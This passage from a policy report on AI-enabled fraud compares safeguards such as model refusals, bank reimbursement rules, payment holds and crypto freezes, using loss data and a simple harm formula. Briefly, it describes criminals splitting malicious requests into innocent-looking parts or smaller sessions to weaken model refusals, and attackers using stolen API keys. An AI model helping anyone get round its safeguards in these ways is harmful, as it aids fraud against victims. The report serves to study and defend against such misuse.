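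The scams linked to AI sellers also received about nine times as many payments a day (35.1 compared with 3.89) and had about nine times the median daily revenue ($4,838 compared with $518). Dividing revenue by payments gives roughly $138 per payment for the scams with AI links and $133 for the others. This is only a rough guide because it mixes medians with averages, but it suggests that the scams linked to AI made more money by collecting more payments rather than larger ones. AI could have helped each worker deal with more victims, or these scams could have had more workers.

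Chainalysis could get a better estimate from the same kind of data. It could measure how each operation's revenue changed after its first payment to an AI seller, then compare that with the change at operations of similar size and age that never made such a payment. The estimate would still be imperfect, because a group might buy AI tools just as it was expanding for other reasons.

Chainalysis classed about 76% of the scams linked to AI sellers as high value and high volume. The sellers' visible customers are therefore mostly large operations, though the data would not include a lone fraudster using a free chatbot.

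### Estimating losses that nobody reported

Many victims never contact the authorities. The July update to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, about seven times what they reported to the FBI. It scales up the $893 million in losses from complaints that mention AI to $6.3 billion. That amount is already part of the $148.2 billion total, although the group's press release said that AI fraud "added another $6.3 billion".

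The method comes from the Consumer Federation of America's original March edition. In a 2017 government survey of 51,200 adults, only 14% of fraud victims had reported the crime to the authorities. Dividing 1 by 0.14 gives a multiplier of about 7.1, which the group applies to the FBI's losses. This involves several assumptions:

- Victims report fraud as often now as they did in 2017.
- Companies report their losses as often as individuals do.
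- Victims who report to the authorities report to the FBI's complaint centre, rather than only to local police.
- The share of money that victims report is the same as the share of incidents.
- For the AI estimate, unreported losses involve AI as often as reported ones do.

The group acknowledges that people may be more likely to report large losses, which could change the result greatly. Suppose 90 people lose $500 each and 10 people lose $50,000 each. If nine of those who lost $500 and five of those who lost $50,000 report it, the reporting rate is 14%, as in the survey. They report $254,500 of the $545,000 lost, so the correct multiplier is about 2.1. Multiplying by 7.1 would give about $1.8 million, more than three times the true loss.

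The group calls its estimate conservative because some studies find even lower reporting rates. But it also cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack said they had contacted law enforcement. Using that rate would lower the 2025 estimate from $148 billion to about $80 billion. The reporting rates in the group's comparison table range from 2.6% to 43%, partly because the studies define reporting differently. Applying that range to the $893 million would give estimates from about $2 billion to $34 billion.

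These multipliers don't help compare criminals, because each one increases every loss by the same proportion. If people are least likely to report small losses, official figures will miss a larger share of the money taken by fraudsters who steal a few hundred dollars at a time. Many of these fraudsters may work alone, but scam compounds and extortion gangs take small sums too.

### No series records the type of offender

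None of these statistics separates lone fraudsters, organised groups and state-linked actors. The same number of complaints could come from the victims of many lone fraudsters or of a single scam compound. IC3's figures for Alabama, for example, list 191 victims and 57 suspects in complaints related to AI. They sort the suspects by crime but don't show whether any worked together.

Organised groups probably took most of the money lost in complaints that mention AI. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses in those complaints, compared with 41% of all losses. The FBI says that organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia are largely responsible for cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. This inference relies on the FBI's judgement about who runs such scams, and it doesn't show how much less the groups would have taken without AI.

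The size of a theft is a poor guide to the size of the group behind it. Asia Times reports that prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old from Brooklyn of leading a $16 million scam in which he and his accomplices posed as customer service staff for a cryptocurrency exchange.

State-linked actors are especially hard to find in complaint data. The FBI's discussion of AI and employment fraud describes job applicants who may be using faked voices, which resembles the North Korean scheme. But the FBI defines employment fraud as a crime against people who think they have been hired. An employer who unknowingly pays a North Korean programmer doesn't fit that definition, and may not see the salary as a loss if the work gets done. The $1.5 billion Bybit theft also seems to be missing from the data, since reported losses in the FBI's entire data breach category came to $435 million.

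INTERPOL's profile of fraud offenders describes them as highly organised, skilled and adaptable, but with only moderate financial resources, probably because fraud costs little to start. The profile combines all kinds of offender, so it can't show which kind gains more from AI. INTERPOL also deals mostly with cross-border crime, which may involve organised groups more often than fraud in general does.

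Linking complaints that share a bank account, cryptocurrency wallet or phone number could produce better data. Burns Koven says one payment to a scam can lead investigators to hundreds of other victims, and sometimes to the compound responsible. Investigators could use these links to estimate how many operations there are and how much money each takes. They would still need arrests, seized devices or intelligence to find out how many people were involved and whether a government was protecting them.

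Police could also examine a random sample of solved cases and record who the offenders worked with, what they used AI for, and how much they earned before and after they started using it. To separate AI's effect from other changes, researchers would need to follow similar offenders who did not use it.

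## Where safeguards would prevent most harm

A scam can fail because an AI service refuses to help, a phone company blocks the call or a bank holds the payment. These safeguards stop different criminals and burden honest people in different ways.

### A rule for comparing safeguards

A rough estimate of the harm a safeguard prevents is:

Harm prevented = H × s × b

- H is the harm the actor would do with AI.
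- s is the share of that harm that depends on the step the safeguard blocks.
- b is the chance that the block holds and the actor finds no substitute.

H includes harm the actor could have done without AI, because a bank that stops a fraudulent payment prevents the loss whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

The next table applies the rule to three invented actors. The first two have the same takings as the lone fraudster and the organised group in the report's invented opening example. Each cell shows s × b, followed by the money saved in a year.

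| Safeguard | Lone fraudster, $40,000 a year | Scam compound, $60 million | State theft team, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services refuse to help | 75% × 30%: $9,000 | 17% × 10%: $1 million | 5% × 5%: $2.5 million |
| Banks stop suspicious payments | 90% × 20%: $7,200 | 60% × 10%: $3.6 million | 0%: nothing |
| Exchanges freeze stolen cryptocurrency | 10% × 20%: $800 | 70% × 5%: $2.1 million | 100% × 20%: $200 million |

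Refusals can prevent only the harm that AI adds, which is three-quarters of the lone fraudster's takings but a sixth of the compound's. The compound also has staff who can look for another model. Refusing about 111 lone fraudsters would save as much money as refusing one compound.

Stopping payments works better against the compound because most of its income has to pass through a bank, whether or not it uses AI. Stopping payments does nothing against a team that steals cryptocurrency directly from an exchange.

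The shares in a column can add up to more than 100%, since the same money may pass through a bank and then a cryptocurrency exchange. The savings overlap for the same reason. If one safeguard stops 30% of a sum and another stops 20% of what is left, together they stop 44% of the original sum.

The results depend heavily on the guesses. If refusals held against the compound 40% of the time instead of 10%, they would save $4 million, more than the bank checks would. Evidence about a safeguard is therefore most useful when it helps estimate s or b.

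### Why scam messages are hard to refuse

Most of what a romance scammer asks a model to write is harmless in itself. A request to translate an affectionate message into Portuguese may come from a scam compound or from someone with a Brazilian girlfriend, and a model cannot distinguish the two from that message alone.

Scammers are also rare among the people who make such requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a scammer, and a filter catches 90% of scammers' requests but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 111 honest requests for every scammer's request it caught.

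Criminals can weaken safeguards by dividing a suspicious job into innocent-looking parts. UK AISI found that models gave more help with these parts than with openly malicious requests, although the answers were still of limited practical use. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who was building spying tools. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less reliable when he spread the work over smaller sessions.

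A company can detect more fraud by looking at a whole account. A persona that courts 40 people at once and steers them all towards the same investment is much more suspicious than any single message. But the company has to analyse intimate conversations to see this, and most of those belong to honest users. This approach also works less well against lone fraudsters, who look more like ordinary customers.

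### Bans, shared warnings and stolen keys

When AI companies find a scam network, they usually ban its accounts and share what they have learned. After OpenAI banned the network in Poipet, it shared further warning signs with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return.

A ban can't stop a system that no longer depends on the company's model. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to design a mass surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform ran on local models, so the ban interrupted the design work but left the finished system running. An organised scam group with its own programmers could be just as hard to stop. A lone fraudster is less likely to have built anything that would keep working after a ban, though he may open another account.

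The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how much fraud the bans prevent. Better measures would be how many banned users come back and whether their scams take less money after the ban.

Shared warnings make it harder for a criminal group to move from one company to the next. In March 2026, eleven companies signed an accord promising to exchange intelligence on scams. The signatories include OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Match Group, which owns dating apps (Courington, 2026, *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud*). They plan to use a Google system called the Global Signal Exchange, according to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*.

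The signatories include the owners of many services where scammers meet victims, but no bank or phone company. A dating app may know that a profile is fake but not which account receives the money, while the bank can see the account but not the fake profile. The tip from WhatsApp that led OpenAI to Poipet suggests that sharing information can work, but it is only one case. Companies also need a way to correct mistakes, because a false warning could get an honest person banned from several services at once.

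Stolen API keys weaken monitoring and bans. Anthropic says an attacker's activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. If the AI company blocks the key, it may cut off an honest business while the attacker switches to another key. Anthropic advises customers to protect these keys as carefully as their other important credentials. This costs customers little, and it would hinder people who run hacking agents for weeks more than scammers, whose conversations cost little even without a stolen key.

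### Vetted access to the strongest models

AI companies increasingly decide who may use a model's most dangerous abilities. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had some of them lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a separate programme that lets vetted defenders use the company's less powerful models with reduced safeguards. Access to Mythos-class models is due to follow. OpenAI's equivalent requires a government ID check. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

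The passkey makes it harder to steal a member's account, while the ID check is meant to keep criminals from joining. But criminals already know how to get false identities past banks and employers. North Korea's fake workers are an obvious threat to programmes like these.

Vetting probably prevents the most harm in hacking, where a stronger model can make a large difference. It does little to prevent romance scams or fake invoices, because a scammer doesn't need the best model to translate a message.

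Safeguards also burden honest users. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to trigger in less than 5% of sessions, which could still interrupt up to 50,000 in every million. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 through an initiative that began with about 50 partners, and it was adding about 150 more organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small security firm that is left out may have to protect its customers with a weaker model than its larger rivals use.

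Companies can also delay a release for everyone. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, were not good enough for more capable models. The pause keeps new abilities from both lone fraudsters and gangs, but only until a competitor releases something similar, and it doesn't affect the models criminals already use.

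### The dispute over open-weight models

None of these measures works once someone runs an open-weight model privately. UK AISI concludes that open-weight models need active monitoring. Since nobody can watch private use, monitoring would have to mean testing new releases, tracking altered versions and studying the models that police find on seized computers.

The case for restricting AI assistants is strongest when criminals lack alternatives. In the UK fraud study, models without guardrails gave far more usable answers. In the simulated romance scams that EconoTimes described, only open models got as far as sending payment details. A lone fraudster who keeps getting refused by mainstream services could use such a model instead.

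Opponents of restrictions can point out that defenders need open models too. A bank can use one to search confidential records for fraud without sending them to an outside company. Researchers can generate scam conversations to study that a closed model might refuse to produce, and security firms without vetted access can adapt an open model to their own work.

Opponents can also argue that restrictions would hardly affect organised groups. The scam compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT every day, and forum members complained that the open models they could run were slow and less capable. If a compound can get translations from an ordinary commercial service, removing open models would prevent almost no harm.

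The two sides disagree about s, the share of harm that depends on open models. That share is probably small for scam compounds today, but it would grow if closed services got much better at spotting scams, or if open models could run a long scam by themselves. The two sides disagree less about b for models that are already public, because nobody can recall files that people have downloaded. Restrictions could affect only future models, and only if developers in other countries also followed them.

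For fraud, the current evidence supports testing powerful open models before release more than a general ban. Developers should run those tests with the guardrails removed, since some criminals will use the models that way. The case for holding a model back is stronger if the tests show that it can carry out serious hacking attacks, because one capable attacker can reach hundreds of organisations.

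### Making banks pay for scams

The best evidence on payment safeguards comes from Britain. Since October 2024, payment firms there have had to reimburse people tricked into sending money to a scammer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms can refuse if the customer was not careful enough, and can deduct up to £100.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compares the first year of this rule with 2023. ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, a transfer the victim makes himself.) The value of these scams on Britain's main instant payment system fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Their value per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116.

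The rule gave receiving banks a new reason to look for money mules' accounts. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size reduced that rate by 52 to 94%. The five that had received the least reduced it by at most 23%, and some didn't reduce it at all. This supports the view that accounts are a good place to intervene.

The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Fraud fell sharply at the worst firms, which Frontier Economics takes as a sign that the rule worked, but firms with unusually high fraud one year would tend to improve the next anyway. Many payment firms did tell Frontier Economics in interviews that the rule had caused or sped up their new controls, which supports its conclusion. Fraud might also have grown without the rule, in which case the true effect was larger than 21%.

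Some of the fraud also seems to have moved. Losses from scam payments sent abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise, the added losses would cancel more than half of the £73 million saving, though the two figures count scams by different dates. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule, and the main figures include many of these payments.

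Scam compounds can probably move in this way more easily than lone fraudsters, because they already operate across borders and collect cryptocurrency. Frontier Economics could not reliably measure the trend in investment scams, the compounds' main business, because victims may take 18 months on average to report them. The 21% fall is therefore better evidence about short domestic scams, which a lone fraudster or small gang can run, than about romance-baiting.

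The rule costs payment firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration, which is less than the £73 million fall in scams. Honest customers face more checks, mainly on payments that look risky, such as transfers abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. There is little sign so far that people invent scams to claim refunds. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value for that reason, though some suspect more false claims than they can prove.

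Reimbursement reduces the harm to victims even when the thief keeps the money, though the bank and ultimately its customers bear the cost. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) puts refunds at £316 million over the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost. Frontier Economics gives a lower figure, 65%, because it includes losses that the rule doesn't cover. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) scheduled a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

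### Delaying payments and checking names

British banks can delay a payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* extended the maximum delay by 72 hours. Guidance from the FCA, the country's financial regulator, limits the total to four business days. The bank must tell the customer and may have to compensate them for any costs the delay causes.

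A delay is most useful against scams that rely on panic. A parent who believes her son has been kidnapped will probably learn within hours that he is safe, but someone who has trusted a fake romantic partner for two months may still want to pay after four days. The rule is therefore likely to stop more fake kidnappings, which suit a lone fraudster, than romance-baiting scams.

Banks can't delay every payment that looks slightly odd. Scams account for about £116 of every £1 million sent. If a bank held the riskiest £1,000 of that million and caught half of the scam money, 94% of the money it held would be legitimate payments.

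Name checks are less disruptive. Before a transfer, the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account, and warns of a mismatch. Britain introduced these checks in 2020, and *Learnings from Europe's Fight Against Payment Fraud* (Crawford, 2025) describes a European version that has since become mandatory.

*Shaping payments in Australia*, published by Pay.UK, which launched Britain's payee name checks, reports a 59% fall in the rate of claims about payments to the wrong account. That figure mostly reflects mistakes, such as mistyped account numbers, so it can't show how much fraud the checks prevent. The checks should help when a scammer claims to be a known company but uses a mule's account. They help less when the victim already expects to pay a stranger.

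The effect of these tools is also hard to separate from that of the reimbursement rule. One firm in the Frontier Economics evaluation introduced payment holds, clearer name-check messages, closer monitoring of incoming money and better warnings. It reported losses about 50% lower than it had forecast, but that result doesn't show which change mattered most.

### Identity checks, phones and adverts

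Better document checks would stop some fake accounts, but criminals can also use real people's identities. The Russian-speaking extortionists in the Anthropic report sent victims to fake verification pages. The victims completed genuine identity checks, and the criminals took over the verified sessions. A more accurate scanner would not have helped, because the documents and faces were real.

Banks could instead limit how much a new account can receive until it has some history. In the earlier example, a gang needed 500 false accounts to move $1 million at $2,000 each. With a $500 limit, it would need 2,000. The limit would also inconvenience honest new customers, such as migrants who need to receive their first wages, so banks would have to make exceptions. Lone fraudsters would probably suffer most, since a group with a steady supply of accounts could absorb some of the cost or rent accounts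 to lone fraudsters.

Controls on phones and adverts act earlier, before the victim has met the scammer. The case for them comes more from how particular operations worked than from measured falls in fraud:

| Measure | Case that supports it | Cost to honest users | Likely effect on criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on bulk SIM cards | The Latvian network whose clients created 49 million accounts | Extra checks for businesses that need many numbers | Raises costs for groups, with little effect on someone who uses one phone |
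| Identity checks for advertisers | The fake dating agency that found its victims through targeted adverts | Delays for small businesses | Stops careless fraudsters, while groups may use stolen or borrowed accounts |
| Faster removal of scam adverts and profiles | Meta's removal of 63,000 sextortion accounts | Some wrongful removals | Disrupts networks, which can replace some of the accounts |

These controls matter more if AI makes conversations cost almost nothing, because a scammer is then limited more by the number of people he can reach. But phone companies and advertising platforms have less reason to act than banks do, because the British rule makes only payment firms pay for the losses. Frontier Economics identifies the incentives of the wider fraud ecosystem as an important limit on what the policy can achieve.

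### Call-back rules in companies

Companies have a cheap defence against fake executives. Before sending money to a new account, an employee calls the person who supposedly asked for it, on a number the company already has. This check works however convincing the deepfake is, and whoever made it. The Arup employee contacted head office only after he had sent the money.

If a company makes 2,000 payments to new accounts each year and each requires a ten-minute call, the calls cost about $16,700 a year at $50 an hour. The victims whom prosecutors listed in the alleged scheme involving fake executives and lawyers lost an average of $5.3 million. The calls would pay for themselves if they prevented one such theft about every 300 years.

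Fraudsters who pose as executives often describe a confidential deal, which gives the employee a reason not to check the payment request. The rule requiring checks therefore has to apply to everyone, including the chief executive, and managers must not punish staff for delaying a genuine payment.

Large companies have particular reason to adopt it, because the British reimbursement rule covers only individuals, very small businesses and some charities. Even if the rule had covered Arup, its £85,000 limit would have been less than 1% of the loss.

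### Laundering networks and scam compounds

Police can disrupt large operations most by targeting the services that many criminals share. The wallets that the Chinese-language laundering networks use each handle about $9 million a year on average, so closing one could disrupt far more crime than catching a typical money mule.

Criminals often rebuild what the police shut down. VerifTools and the ransomware platform that police disrupted in 2024 both came back, but the ransomware platform depended on its reputation and had few victims afterwards. The "guarantee" marketplaces that hold money for launderers and their customers also depend on trust, so a police operation might hurt them more than it hurt VerifTools. If it did, lone fraudsters who know no launderer personally would lose an important supplier, while established gangs could use their own contacts.

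Freezing stolen cryptocurrency is the most valuable measure against North Korea's thefts. After the Binance theft, about $2.85 billion of the $6.3 billion (45%) was frozen, far more than Britain saves each year from the reimbursement rule. The freeze must happen quickly, and the type of currency matters because only some have an issuer who can freeze coins. However, an exchange may sometimes lock an honest customer's money by mistake.

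OpenAI argues that effective action against scams must also target the criminal organisations behind them. AI could make that harder, because if models took over the conversations, a division like the one in Myanmar would need only about 40 people, who could move to another building or country much more easily than 300. Raids may then prevent less fraud than they do now. They would still free trafficked workers where compounds hold them, provided the police treat them as victims and don't prosecute them for the scams they were forced to run.
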